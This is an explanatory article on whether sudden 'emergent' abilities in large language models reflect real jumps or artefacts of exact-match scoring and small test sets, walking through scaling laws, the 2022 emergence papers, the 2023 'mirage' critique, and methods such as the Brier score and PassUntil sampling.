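# Whether Sudden Abilities in Large AI Models Become Predictable with More Data and Smoother Metrics

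## The claim that large models gain abilities suddenly

Emergent abilities of large language models are abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict from the smaller models' scores. The phrase came into wide use in 2022, after researchers, many at Google and Anthropic, had collected tasks, from three-digit addition to exam questions, on which models of several sizes did little better than guessing and a still larger model did well. Critics replied that much of the surprise came from how the models were tested. They argued that if tests gave partial credit, asked more questions, and averaged over more tasks, scores would rise gradually with model size and forecasters could extrapolate them.

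The dispute depends on two ways of measuring a model, one using ordinary text and the other using test questions. Their results change quite differently as models grow.

### Prediction, loss and scaling laws

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), a token averages about 0.7 words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network) to raise the probability of the actual next token. Developers don't program in rules of grammar or arithmetic. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergence that developers learn what a model can do only after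 training it.

Pretraining loss measures how well the prediction goes. It is the average, over all the tokens in a body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(true token | the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Lower is better. Zero is out of reach, because the words so far never fully settle the next one.

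Loss falls in a remarkably orderly way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, with enough training data, one formula fitted them:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. A model with 100 million parameters should have a loss of about 2.83, and one with a billion a loss of about 2.38. This means the typical probability assigned to the true token rises from roughly 6% to roughly 9%. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. A formula that relates loss or a test score to the scale of training is called a scaling law. Scale can mean parameters, training data or training compute, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The exponent for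 compute is about 0.050, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%.

The attraction is obvious: train a few cheap models, draw the line, and read off the loss of an expensive one. It is not quite that easy. A later formula, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), adds separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D) to a floor, E, that no model can get below:

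L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model introduced with it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute grew. So loss can be predicted only to a degree, even though it is the most predictable quantity in the field.

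### Benchmarks and the first reported jump

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add, translate or answer a medical question, which researchers test with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers, and both affect the score. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25% on average. The arithmetic benchmark in the GPT-3 paper had 2,000 random problems of each type. It was scored by exact match, which gives one point for a completely correct answer and none for anything else, so a model that guesses scores close to zero.

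OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and gave each one a few solved examples before every question (few-shot prompting). The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. The next largest, with 13 billion, got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of everything harder. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the result, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems. But on most of the word-scrambling puzzles in the same paper, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size.

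*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already hinted that the underlying improvement was smoother. The loss on the correct answer to arithmetic problems fell steadily as models grew, and the paper also described "phases of learning". When asked to name the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models gave no significant probability to any sensible name. Larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

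### What researchers reported in 2022

Two papers turned such observations into a general thesis. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that large models combine predictable overall performance with unpredictable performance on particular tasks. They noted that GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters scored under 1% on three-digit addition, while the 13-billion model scored 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model, stayed under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion. They reasoned that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly, much as a day's weather is harder to predict than a season's average. This shows how the two patterns can coexist, but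 doesn't explain why or when performance on a given task should jump.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, supplied the definition that most later work uses. They call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from small models, and that its curve has a characteristic shape: near-random scores up to some threshold of scale, then scores well above random. (The word has older senses in physics and philosophy, which ask for rather more than a curve.) Some of their examples:

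| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

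Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the problem and that a different design might be needed. PaLM, which was several times larger but had the same broad design, beat chance. The developers' informed guess about what scale could not do was wrong, which is more persuasive evidence of a surprise than an odd-looking graph.

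In the well-known addition example, Wei and colleagues say the ability appears at 13 billion parameters, where the score was 8%. The much larger rise, to 80%, came at 175 billion. Whether the ability starts at the smaller or larger size depends on whether 8% counts as having it.

Wei later compiled a longer list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Of the 137 entries, 51 are individual subjects within MMLU and another 67 come from a single collection of tests, BIG-Bench, so the total needs careful interpretation. The size at which an ability appears can also differ between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

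BIG-Bench itself, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, came with a paper by Srivastava and colleagues (2022), *Beyond the Imitation Game*, that tried to put numbers on the shape of a curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate its two scores. Put the models in order of size and note the step in performance from each to the next. Then:

Linearity = (highest score − lowest score) / root mean square of the steps

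Breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / root median square of the steps

Linearity and breakthroughness are both negative if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. They differ in that linearity uses the mean of the squared steps between scores, while breakthroughness uses the median. One huge step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so a curve with a single leap gets low linearity and high breakthroughness. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70. The median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5, while linearity is about 2.1. If the models had climbed from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both measures would be 3.

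These formulas are useful for sorting tasks, but they use the order of the models and ignore how far apart they are in size. If a developer skips the intermediate sizes before the largest model, the last step will be bigger and the breakthroughness higher, with no change in how the ability grows. The early evidence had such gaps. GPT-3 had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and for Gopher on MMLU, Wei and colleagues compare a model of 280 billion parameters with a next-largest model of 7 billion. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, even a smooth S-shaped curve can look like a break.

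Researchers also knew in 2022 that scoring rules could mislead. Berti and colleagues report that the leaps in the BIG-Bench paper disappeared under scores that gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues examined six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was falling even at model sizes where the usual score stayed flat. They did not think this settled the question, because performance on three tasks that required written answers still jumped under several partial-credit scores, and the falling loss could not be used to predict the size at which the usual score would rise sharply.

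GPT-3 and PaLM are several generations old, and many of the tasks that were hard for them no longer are. The 2022 list included maths word problems as something that needed a very large model and a special prompt. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4% on a standard set of these problems for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The general question of whether the next such ability will come as a surprise remains open.

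### Sharpness and unpredictability

The 2022 paper's argument requires abilities to appear both sharply and unpredictably. An ability appears sharply if most of the improvement happens within a narrow range of scale. It appears unpredictably if someone with only the smaller models' results could not have predicted roughly at what scale it would appear, or how good the larger model would be. CSET observes that the paper's one-sentence definition mentions neither property. Taken literally, the definition would also cover an adult basketball player's skills, which are absent at age five and develop gradually over years.

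A sudden change can still be predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but a thermometer lets us predict when. Something similar can hold for language models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* examined four BIG-Bench tasks that had been listed as emergent and could often forecast where performance would rise steeply, using only results from models that scored slightly above chance.

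Gradual change can also be unpredictable, as when a share price drifts for years without a jump. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang of two large collections of public language models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones, further gains became unpredictable, and scores on three tests declined. Public models come from many developers with different methods, so some of that scatter probably reflects the methods rather than scale.

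Much of the argument over emergence conflates the claim that abilities appear sharply with the claim that they appear unpredictably. Showing that a curve is smooth answers the first claim, but answering the second requires forecasting the large model's score before seeing it. CSET notes that critics devised their smoother measures only after the jumps had been observed.

Models can also surprise people with abilities that nobody had thought to test. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes predicting which abilities a model of a given size will have from predicting every ability such models could ever develop. The first kind of prediction requires a test whose results can be predicted. Ganguli and colleagues point out that because people can type anything into a language model, whole areas of competence may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask about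 them.

### The claim, in three parts

The critics' case took shape in a 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* In its broad form, the case recommends three changes to measurement. They are easy to confuse, but each could succeed or fail independently.

"More data" here means more test questions or more sampled answers to each question, not more training text. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 will most likely score zero on a 2,000-question test, and so will a model that can solve none. A big enough test distinguishes the two, and small models' scores may then show a trend where they had looked flat, even though the models' abilities and the scoring rule haven't changed.

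A smoother score gives credit for partial progress, for instance by recording the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It therefore measures something different from an all-or-nothing score. If only a completely correct answer matters in practice, a forecaster must still convert the smooth score into the all-or-nothing one, and that conversion may be inaccurate.

Broader scores average over many tasks, so they may rise steadily even if scores on individual tasks jump at different model sizes. Researchers could see this steady rise and still not know which task will jump next.

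That last gap matters most for dangerous abilities. CSET's example is a model that at some scale becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Developers who can predict this can prepare safeguards and decide who gets access before training finishes. Otherwise they depend on tests of the finished model, which CSET warns are much better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent. A smooth measure may also be hard to find for the most worrying abilities. To find out whether language models helped people plan a biological attack, the research organisation RAND had teams spend hundreds of hours writing plans, some with a model and some without, and then scored the results. CSET thinks a continuous measure that could predict the outcome of such a trial for future models may exist, but would not be straightforward to develop.

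## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

Smoother scoring has received the most attention of the critics' three proposals, probably because it comes with an explanation of the jumps. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that a model's chance of getting each token right can improve steadily with size while its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. They attributed most of the apparent jump to the scoring rule, and argued that tests with too few questions and model families with too few large models exaggerate it.

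The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this effect to an athlete training for a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty within a short stretch of training.

### From loss to exact match

The derivation begins with the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that within a family of models the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

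L(N) = (N/c)^(−a)

where c and a are positive constants. They use a power law only for illustration, and another smooth decline would serve as well.

Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the chance of getting one token right:

p = exp(−L(N))

Now take an answer of K tokens, such as a sum with K digits. Under exact match the answer earns a point only if all K tokens are right. If every token has the same chance p, and errors are independent of each other, then:

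Exact match ≈ p^K = exp(−K × L(N))

The alternative score is token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Counting only replacements, each of the K tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so:

Token edit distance ≈ K × (1 − p)

The true figure is a little higher, because models sometimes write too many tokens or too few. Lower is better here, as with loss.

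| Chance of each token being right (p) | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Edit distance, 5 tokens | Edit distance, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 0.08% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 54% | 0.15 | 0.6 |

On 20-token answers, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises exact match from about one in a million to about one in 1,250. A model would most likely score zero both times on a test with a few hundred questions. The much smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.97 raises exact match from 12% to 54%. For an answer of K tokens, the slope of p^K is K × p^(K−1), so with 20 tokens an extra percentage point of p adds about 11 points of exact match when p is 0.97 and practically nothing when p is 0.5. With edit distance, an extra point of p improves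 the score by the same amount at any value of p.

When exact match is plotted against model size instead of p, it depends only on K × L(N), so an answer four times as long needs a loss one quarter as large for the same score. Under a power law, that requires a model larger by a fixed factor (16 if a is 0.5). On the usual logarithmic axis, a longer answer therefore moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. The curve's steepness depends on how quickly the loss on the answer's tokens falls as model size increases.

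The scoring rule can explain only part of the jump in GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, which went from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If all the problems are about equally hard, the total loss on an answer must have fallen from about 2.5 to 0.22, a factor of 11, while the model grew by a factor of 13. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, the loss would have fallen by only 18%. Exact match can explain why the smaller models scored so poorly, but the loss on addition must also have been falling far faster than the loss on text in general, and the p^K formula doesn't explain why.

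### Thresholds and the Brier score

The average exact-match score rises steeply with model size, but it would trace a continuous curve if one could sample endlessly from models of every size. Under multiple-choice grade, the other common rule, a model's score on a question jumps from zero to one when it gives the correct option more probability than any other.

Suppose a question has two options, and four models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The grade changes only between the second and third models, whose probabilities differ by only 0.02. This jump doesn't require a long answer, since the model only has to pick a letter. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that jumps on multiple-choice tests therefore undermine the idea that emergence occurs only in tasks with many steps.

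The Brier score removes the step because it uses the probability itself. With two options it is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct answer:

Brier score = (1 − p)²

For the four models, the Brier scores are 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16, where lower is better. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.49 to 0.51 improves the score by about 0.02, as does raising it from 0.51 to 0.53, so the score doesn't jump at one half. The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probabilities, not by exaggerating its confidence.

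A real test contains many questions, and the threshold produces a jump in the total only if many of them cross it at about the same model size. If the crossing points are far apart, even multiple-choice grades will rise gradually. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the general case as follows:

A = P(Z > τ)

Here Z is a continuous score that the benchmark doesn't report, τ is the threshold, and A is the share of cases in which Z exceeds τ. Z can improve steadily with the logarithm of scale while A jumps. Zhao advises anyone about to claim emergence to try a continuous score where one exists, vary the prompts, and look inside the model for measures of progress that change before the visible jump.

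The distinction between steep scores and thresholds is less clear in practice. The p^K formula assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities (temperature 1). At temperature 0, the model always outputs its most probable token, so each token in the answer has its own threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted their arithmetic results at both settings.

A score that gives partial credit can also change sharply. ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures the overlap between a model's text and reference texts, fell steeply in Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU, another overlap score, multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word run.

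### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, the source of the best-known examples. In March 2023, outsiders could query four of these models through OpenAI's service, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, giving two solved examples each time, and then scored the same answers twice.

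Under exact match, when the correct answer had four or five digits, the smaller models had little success on either task and scores rose steeply at the largest. Under token edit distance, scores improved gradually from each model to the next. Both analyses used the same model answers, so the scoring must have caused the difference.

The formulas also predict that each additional token in an answer multiplies exact match by p and adds a roughly constant amount to edit distance. The results roughly matched both predictions. This is better support than the smooth curve alone, because the researchers derived the effect of answer length from the formulas and then found it in the data. A larger set of problems also showed that the small models' exact-match scores were above chance.

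The test still covers only four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the third and fourth, so its evidence is as sparse as the early evidence for jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues call the improvement under edit distance predictable, but they did not use the three smaller models to forecast the fourth's score.

### The survey of BIG-Bench

Most of the other model families in the 2022 papers were closed to outsiders, so the researchers worked from published BIG-Bench scores. They reasoned that a jump should show up under every reasonable metric if the ability really appears suddenly, but only under a few particular metrics if the scoring produces the jump.

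To look for sudden jumps in performance as models grew, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an "emergence score", which BIG-Bench calls "breakthroughness", for each combination of task, metric and model family. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks listed as preferred, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. Because a high score only suggests a jump, they also checked Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities. The jumps on that list appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

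The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because those two rules are common ways to score a test. It would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use them. If nine tasks in ten used one or the other, about nine jumps in ten would appear under them even if scoring made no difference. The same task often has several metrics and shows a jump under only some of them. This finding is stronger evidence because the task stays the same.

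Schaeffer and colleagues also say that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to about 88,000. Either way, a search through that many curves will probably turn up a few sudden rises that arose by chance.

The researchers could check this directly for one model family, Google's LaMDA, because BIG-Bench includes its outputs. They rescored the tasks on which LaMDA had shown emergence under multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, this comparison keeps the models' outputs fixed and changes only the scoring rule, so it is considerably better evidence than a count of metrics. However, it covers only one family and starts from tasks whose scores had jumped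 under a rule with a built-in step.

### Jumps made on purpose

If harsh scoring creates jumps, researchers should be able to produce them in models where nobody has seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues chose image models to test this because they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in vision.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress an image in a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. As the researchers widened the middle layer, the average squared error of the rebuilt photographs fell smoothly. They then invented a score, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

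In two other experiments, they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters, and convolutional networks, an older design for images, to classify handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose with model size as usual. When a network had to classify every image in a group correctly to earn a point, scores stayed low for small networks and then rose steeply for larger ones. With the digits, the effect was clearest when they plotted only a few network sizes. Because the images in a group are independent, p^K is a fair description of the score here, not just an approximation.

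These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can make smooth improvement look like a convincing jump, but they can't show that this caused the jumps in language models. The evidence for that comes from the rescored arithmetic and the LaMDA test.

### Errors that depend on each other

The derivation's weakest assumption is that every token has the same chance of being right, regardless of whether the others are right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but add that the formula still gives curves of the right general shape.

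The chance of an exact match on one question can be calculated without assuming that token errors are independent. A model's loss on each token is the negative log of the probability it gives that token after the true earlier tokens, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. At temperature 1, the chance of an exact match is therefore exp(−total loss on the answer).

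The formula becomes approximate when losses are averaged over questions. If half the answers on a test had a total loss of 0.1 and the other half had a total loss of 10, the model would get about 90% of the easy half right and almost none of the hard half, for an overall score of 45%. The average total loss would be 5.05, for which the formula gives a score of 0.6%. A forecaster who knows only the average loss can therefore be badly wrong about the score.

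A worse problem with edit distance is that very different patterns of error can produce the same average. For example, a model's five-digit answers might have an average of 2.5 wrong digits. If the errors are independent and equally likely at every position, about 3% of the answers will be completely right. If half the answers are completely right and the other half have every digit wrong, the share is 50%. If the model always gets the digit in one particular position wrong, no answers will be completely right.

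Real models concentrate their errors in particular places. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) trained two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Accuracy on the first and last digits of the product was above 95%, even with the smallest of the four training sets, but it dropped to around 10% in the middle, where the carrying is hardest. If a six-digit product has four digits at 95% and two at 10%, the model gets two thirds of its digits right on average. Raising two thirds to the sixth power suggests 9% of products should be correct, but multiplying the individual digits' accuracies gives 0.8%.

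Errors also tend to occur together. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so knowing the rest of the product shouldn't help a model find it. But *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) reports that supplying all the correct earlier digits of a five-digit by five-digit product raised the average probability the model gave to the correct last digit from 0.13 to 0.43 for Llama 2-13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 for Mistral-7B. A model that writes its own earlier digits will often get some of them wrong, which probably makes its last digit less likely to be correct.

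Long tasks make the assumption of a constant error rate look shakier still. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same formula to steps instead of tokens. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the longest task it can finish with a success rate of s is about:

Number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. This calculation assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, which Sinha and colleagues then tested. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

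All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers suspected that a model's own mistakes made further mistakes more likely, so they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. Models did worse at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

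For ordinary models, then, p^K is too optimistic if p is measured at the first step. It may be too pessimistic for ordinary prose. With a 1% chance of error per token, p^K implies that a model would produce a flawless 1,000-token text about once in 23,000 attempts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens account for much of the risk of error, so K should be the number of consequential choices, not tokens. They base this argument on other people's results and don't fit it to a benchmark, so the correction is plausible rather than measured.

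Even with these complications, a sharp jump in the score need not reflect a sharp change in the model. Exact match is a product of many probabilities whether or not the errors are independent, and small models will still score near zero on long answers. But the simple conversion from edit distance to exact match, which a forecaster would need, no longer holds.

### Whether partial credit measures the same ability

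Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, makes a more basic objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. People who ask a chatbot for 15 + 23 want 38. Wei grants that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he thinks partial credit doesn't help in judging whether a model can add, and that any scheme for awarding it is arbitrary. Researchers build models to do well on benchmarks, so he thinks a benchmark should reward the behaviour people want.

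Edit distance can score arithmetic answers strangely. Suppose the right answer is 5000 and each digit is a token. An answer of 4999 is off by one but gets no credit, because all four digits are wrong. An answer of 9000 has only one wrong digit and gets most of the credit. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, includes the complaint that exact match treats a small numerical error like an enormous one. Edit distance doesn't fix this, because it measures how much of the text matches rather than how close the number is.

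A more serious worry is that a model can earn partial credit without getting closer to the ability in question. In multiplication, for example, a model could learn to find the leading digit by estimating the size of the product, and the last digit by multiplying the two final digits. Its edit distance would improve steadily, but it still couldn't carry through the middle of the calculation. If it later learned to, the change in its usefulness would be real.

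The Brier score has a milder form of the same problem. A student who needs the right answer gains nothing when the model's probability for it rises from 0.30 to 0.49, because the model still recommends the wrong one. The student benefits only when the right answer becomes the model's top choice. A user who sees the probabilities and can act on them benefits from the smaller rise, but few people use a chatbot that way.

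Exact correctness matters even more when a task has many steps. Windows on Theory uses this point against the claim that the 2023 paper refutes all emergence. Completing a chain of reasoning requires getting every step right, so the chance of success rises sharply even if accuracy on each step improves slowly. Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a short test, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. If people pay for finished tasks, the steep curve for task completion reflects economic value better than the gradual curve for single-step accuracy.

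Windows on Theory adds that researchers often can't break a complex task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it. They can count digits in addition, but it is much less obvious what to count in a mathematical proof.

All this is a good reason to keep reporting exact match. It isn't a good reason to reject the explanation of where the jump comes from. Wei's objection concerns what is worth measuring, while the p^K argument concerns whether a sudden rise in the score implies a sudden change in the model, and Wei accepts that on some tasks a smooth score improves underneath a sharp one. He also allows that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it helped to predict exact match. When he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. (Whether it counts for much to find a smooth score after the jump is a separate dispute, about what prediction requires.)

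### What the critics concede

Schaeffer and colleagues make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They argue that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages produced by the analysis, but say they are not denying that large language models can have such abilities. They accept that the best metric may depend on what people value, and they know of no research on whether human judgements of quality also have thresholds. If people find a nearly correct answer worthless, a score with a threshold describes their view accurately.

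They also leave room for other causes. The scaling law might have a break, so that loss begins to fall faster at some size. Or models might learn from text in discrete pieces, and a task might become possible only when a model has learned every piece the task requires. Some abilities could appear abruptly for reasons like these, while others only seem to. On a given task, a researcher can create a jump with one metric and remove it with another, so smoothness under edit distance and sharpness under exact match both depend partly on the metric.

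Schaeffer and colleagues were less careful at first. In their May 2023 preprint, they concluded from the mathematical model that the researcher's choice of metric creates emergent abilities. In the conference version, they wrote instead that the choice of metric "can" explain the observed emergence without any fundamental change in the models. Also in May 2023, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments on four-digit sums and LaMDA's multiple-choice answers could not support a forecast that broad. By September 2024, in the Imbue podcast interview *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*, he thought the question was unsettled and that models might have emergent abilities after all. The main lesson he drew was that forecasters have to consider together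 how the model improves, which metric they use, and how much test data they have.

The paper's practical advice is that continuous scores are probably better for forecasting. Researchers who need exact match can keep it, but they may need a much larger test.

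## How more test data reveals success rates that looked like zero

On a 100-question test, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. More test data can reveal smaller success rates under the same scoring rule, which should appeal to people who, like Wei, want to keep exact match.

Researchers can collect more data by writing more questions, sampling more answers to each question, training models of in-between sizes, or training several models of the same size with different random seeds. Extra questions, samples and sizes help show whether the small models' success rates were really zero. Repeated training runs matter mainly for jumps that remain under smoother metrics.

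### What a score of zero leaves open

Let p be the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. If a test scores n independent answers, the chance that none of them is correct is:

P(zero) = (1 − p)^n

A model with a pass rate of 0.5% has a 0.995^100, or about 61%, chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. So a model that succeeds once in 200 tries will, more often than not, appear unable to do the task. Even a model with a pass rate of 3% would score zero about 5% of the time, so a zero on 100 questions is compatible with any rate up to about 3%. As a rule of thumb, if a model fails all n questions, the 95% upper limit on its pass rate is 3/n. For a score of zero on the 2,000-problem arithmetic tests in the GPT-3 paper, that limit is 0.15%.

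It takes far more samples to measure a small rate than to notice that it isn't zero. The typical error in a measured rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is about 1/√(n × p), and n × p is the expected number of passes. Getting the error down to 10% therefore takes about 100 passes, or 100/p samples. (About a third of measurements will still miss by more than 10%. Being 95% sure takes nearly four times as many samples.)

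| True pass rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one pass | Samples to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 60 | 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 600 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 300,000 | 10 million |

Extra questions and extra samples per question aren't interchangeable. Suppose a model always solves 1% of a certain kind of question and never solves the rest. A test with 100 such questions might include none that it can solve, or three, and sampling each question 1,000 times would give the same result each time, so only more questions would help. If the model instead had a 1% chance of solving every question, more questions or more samples would both help. Extra samples are also useless at temperature 0, where the model gives the same answer every time. The choice of questions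 matters less when researchers compare models of different sizes on the same test.

### Extra arithmetic problems for GPT-3

In the 2023 mirage paper, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that the smaller GPT-3 models had low but nonzero exact-match scores on arithmetic, and that a larger test would show this. They generated more two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems and scored the answers by the same rule. All four models, including the one with 350 million parameters, scored above chance on both tasks.

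This answers the complaint that the critics removed the jump by switching to a more lenient score, since no answer got partial credit here. But beating chance is easy in arithmetic. Two four-digit numbers can add up to anything from 2,000 to 19,998, and even the best fixed guess is right only once in 9,000 problems. A model that had learned only to estimate the rough size of the answer would beat that rate without being able to add. The result therefore shows that the small models had some relevant skill, but not that they had a weak version of the large model's method.

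### Model sizes between the points

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition went from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, with no model in between. These two published scores fit a smooth rise and a sudden jump equally well. If the negative logarithm of the score fell as a power law over that range, a 48-billion-parameter model would have scored about 47%. If the ability had switched on at a particular size, that model would have scored close to either 8% or 80%.

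Filling a gap between model sizes is expensive because each new point requires a training run, while adding test questions only requires running existing models. Filling the gap also does little to help forecasters. When the largest model had 13 billion parameters, the score of a 48-billion-parameter model would itself have been the surprise. Forecasters need results from more models below the largest existing size, and more test samples from each, because these models often score too close to zero for an ordinary test to measure.

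### Sampling until something passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, combined the two. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question one at a time and checks each one, stopping when a set number, r, have passed. If that takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is:

PU = r / K

If sampling stops after r passes, r is 2, and the second pass comes on the 5,000th sample, the estimated success rate is 2/5,000, or 0.04%. Easy questions need only a few samples, so hard questions use most of them. The resolution is infinite only if the number of samples is unlimited. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most 10,000 samples on programming problems and 100,000 on other tasks.

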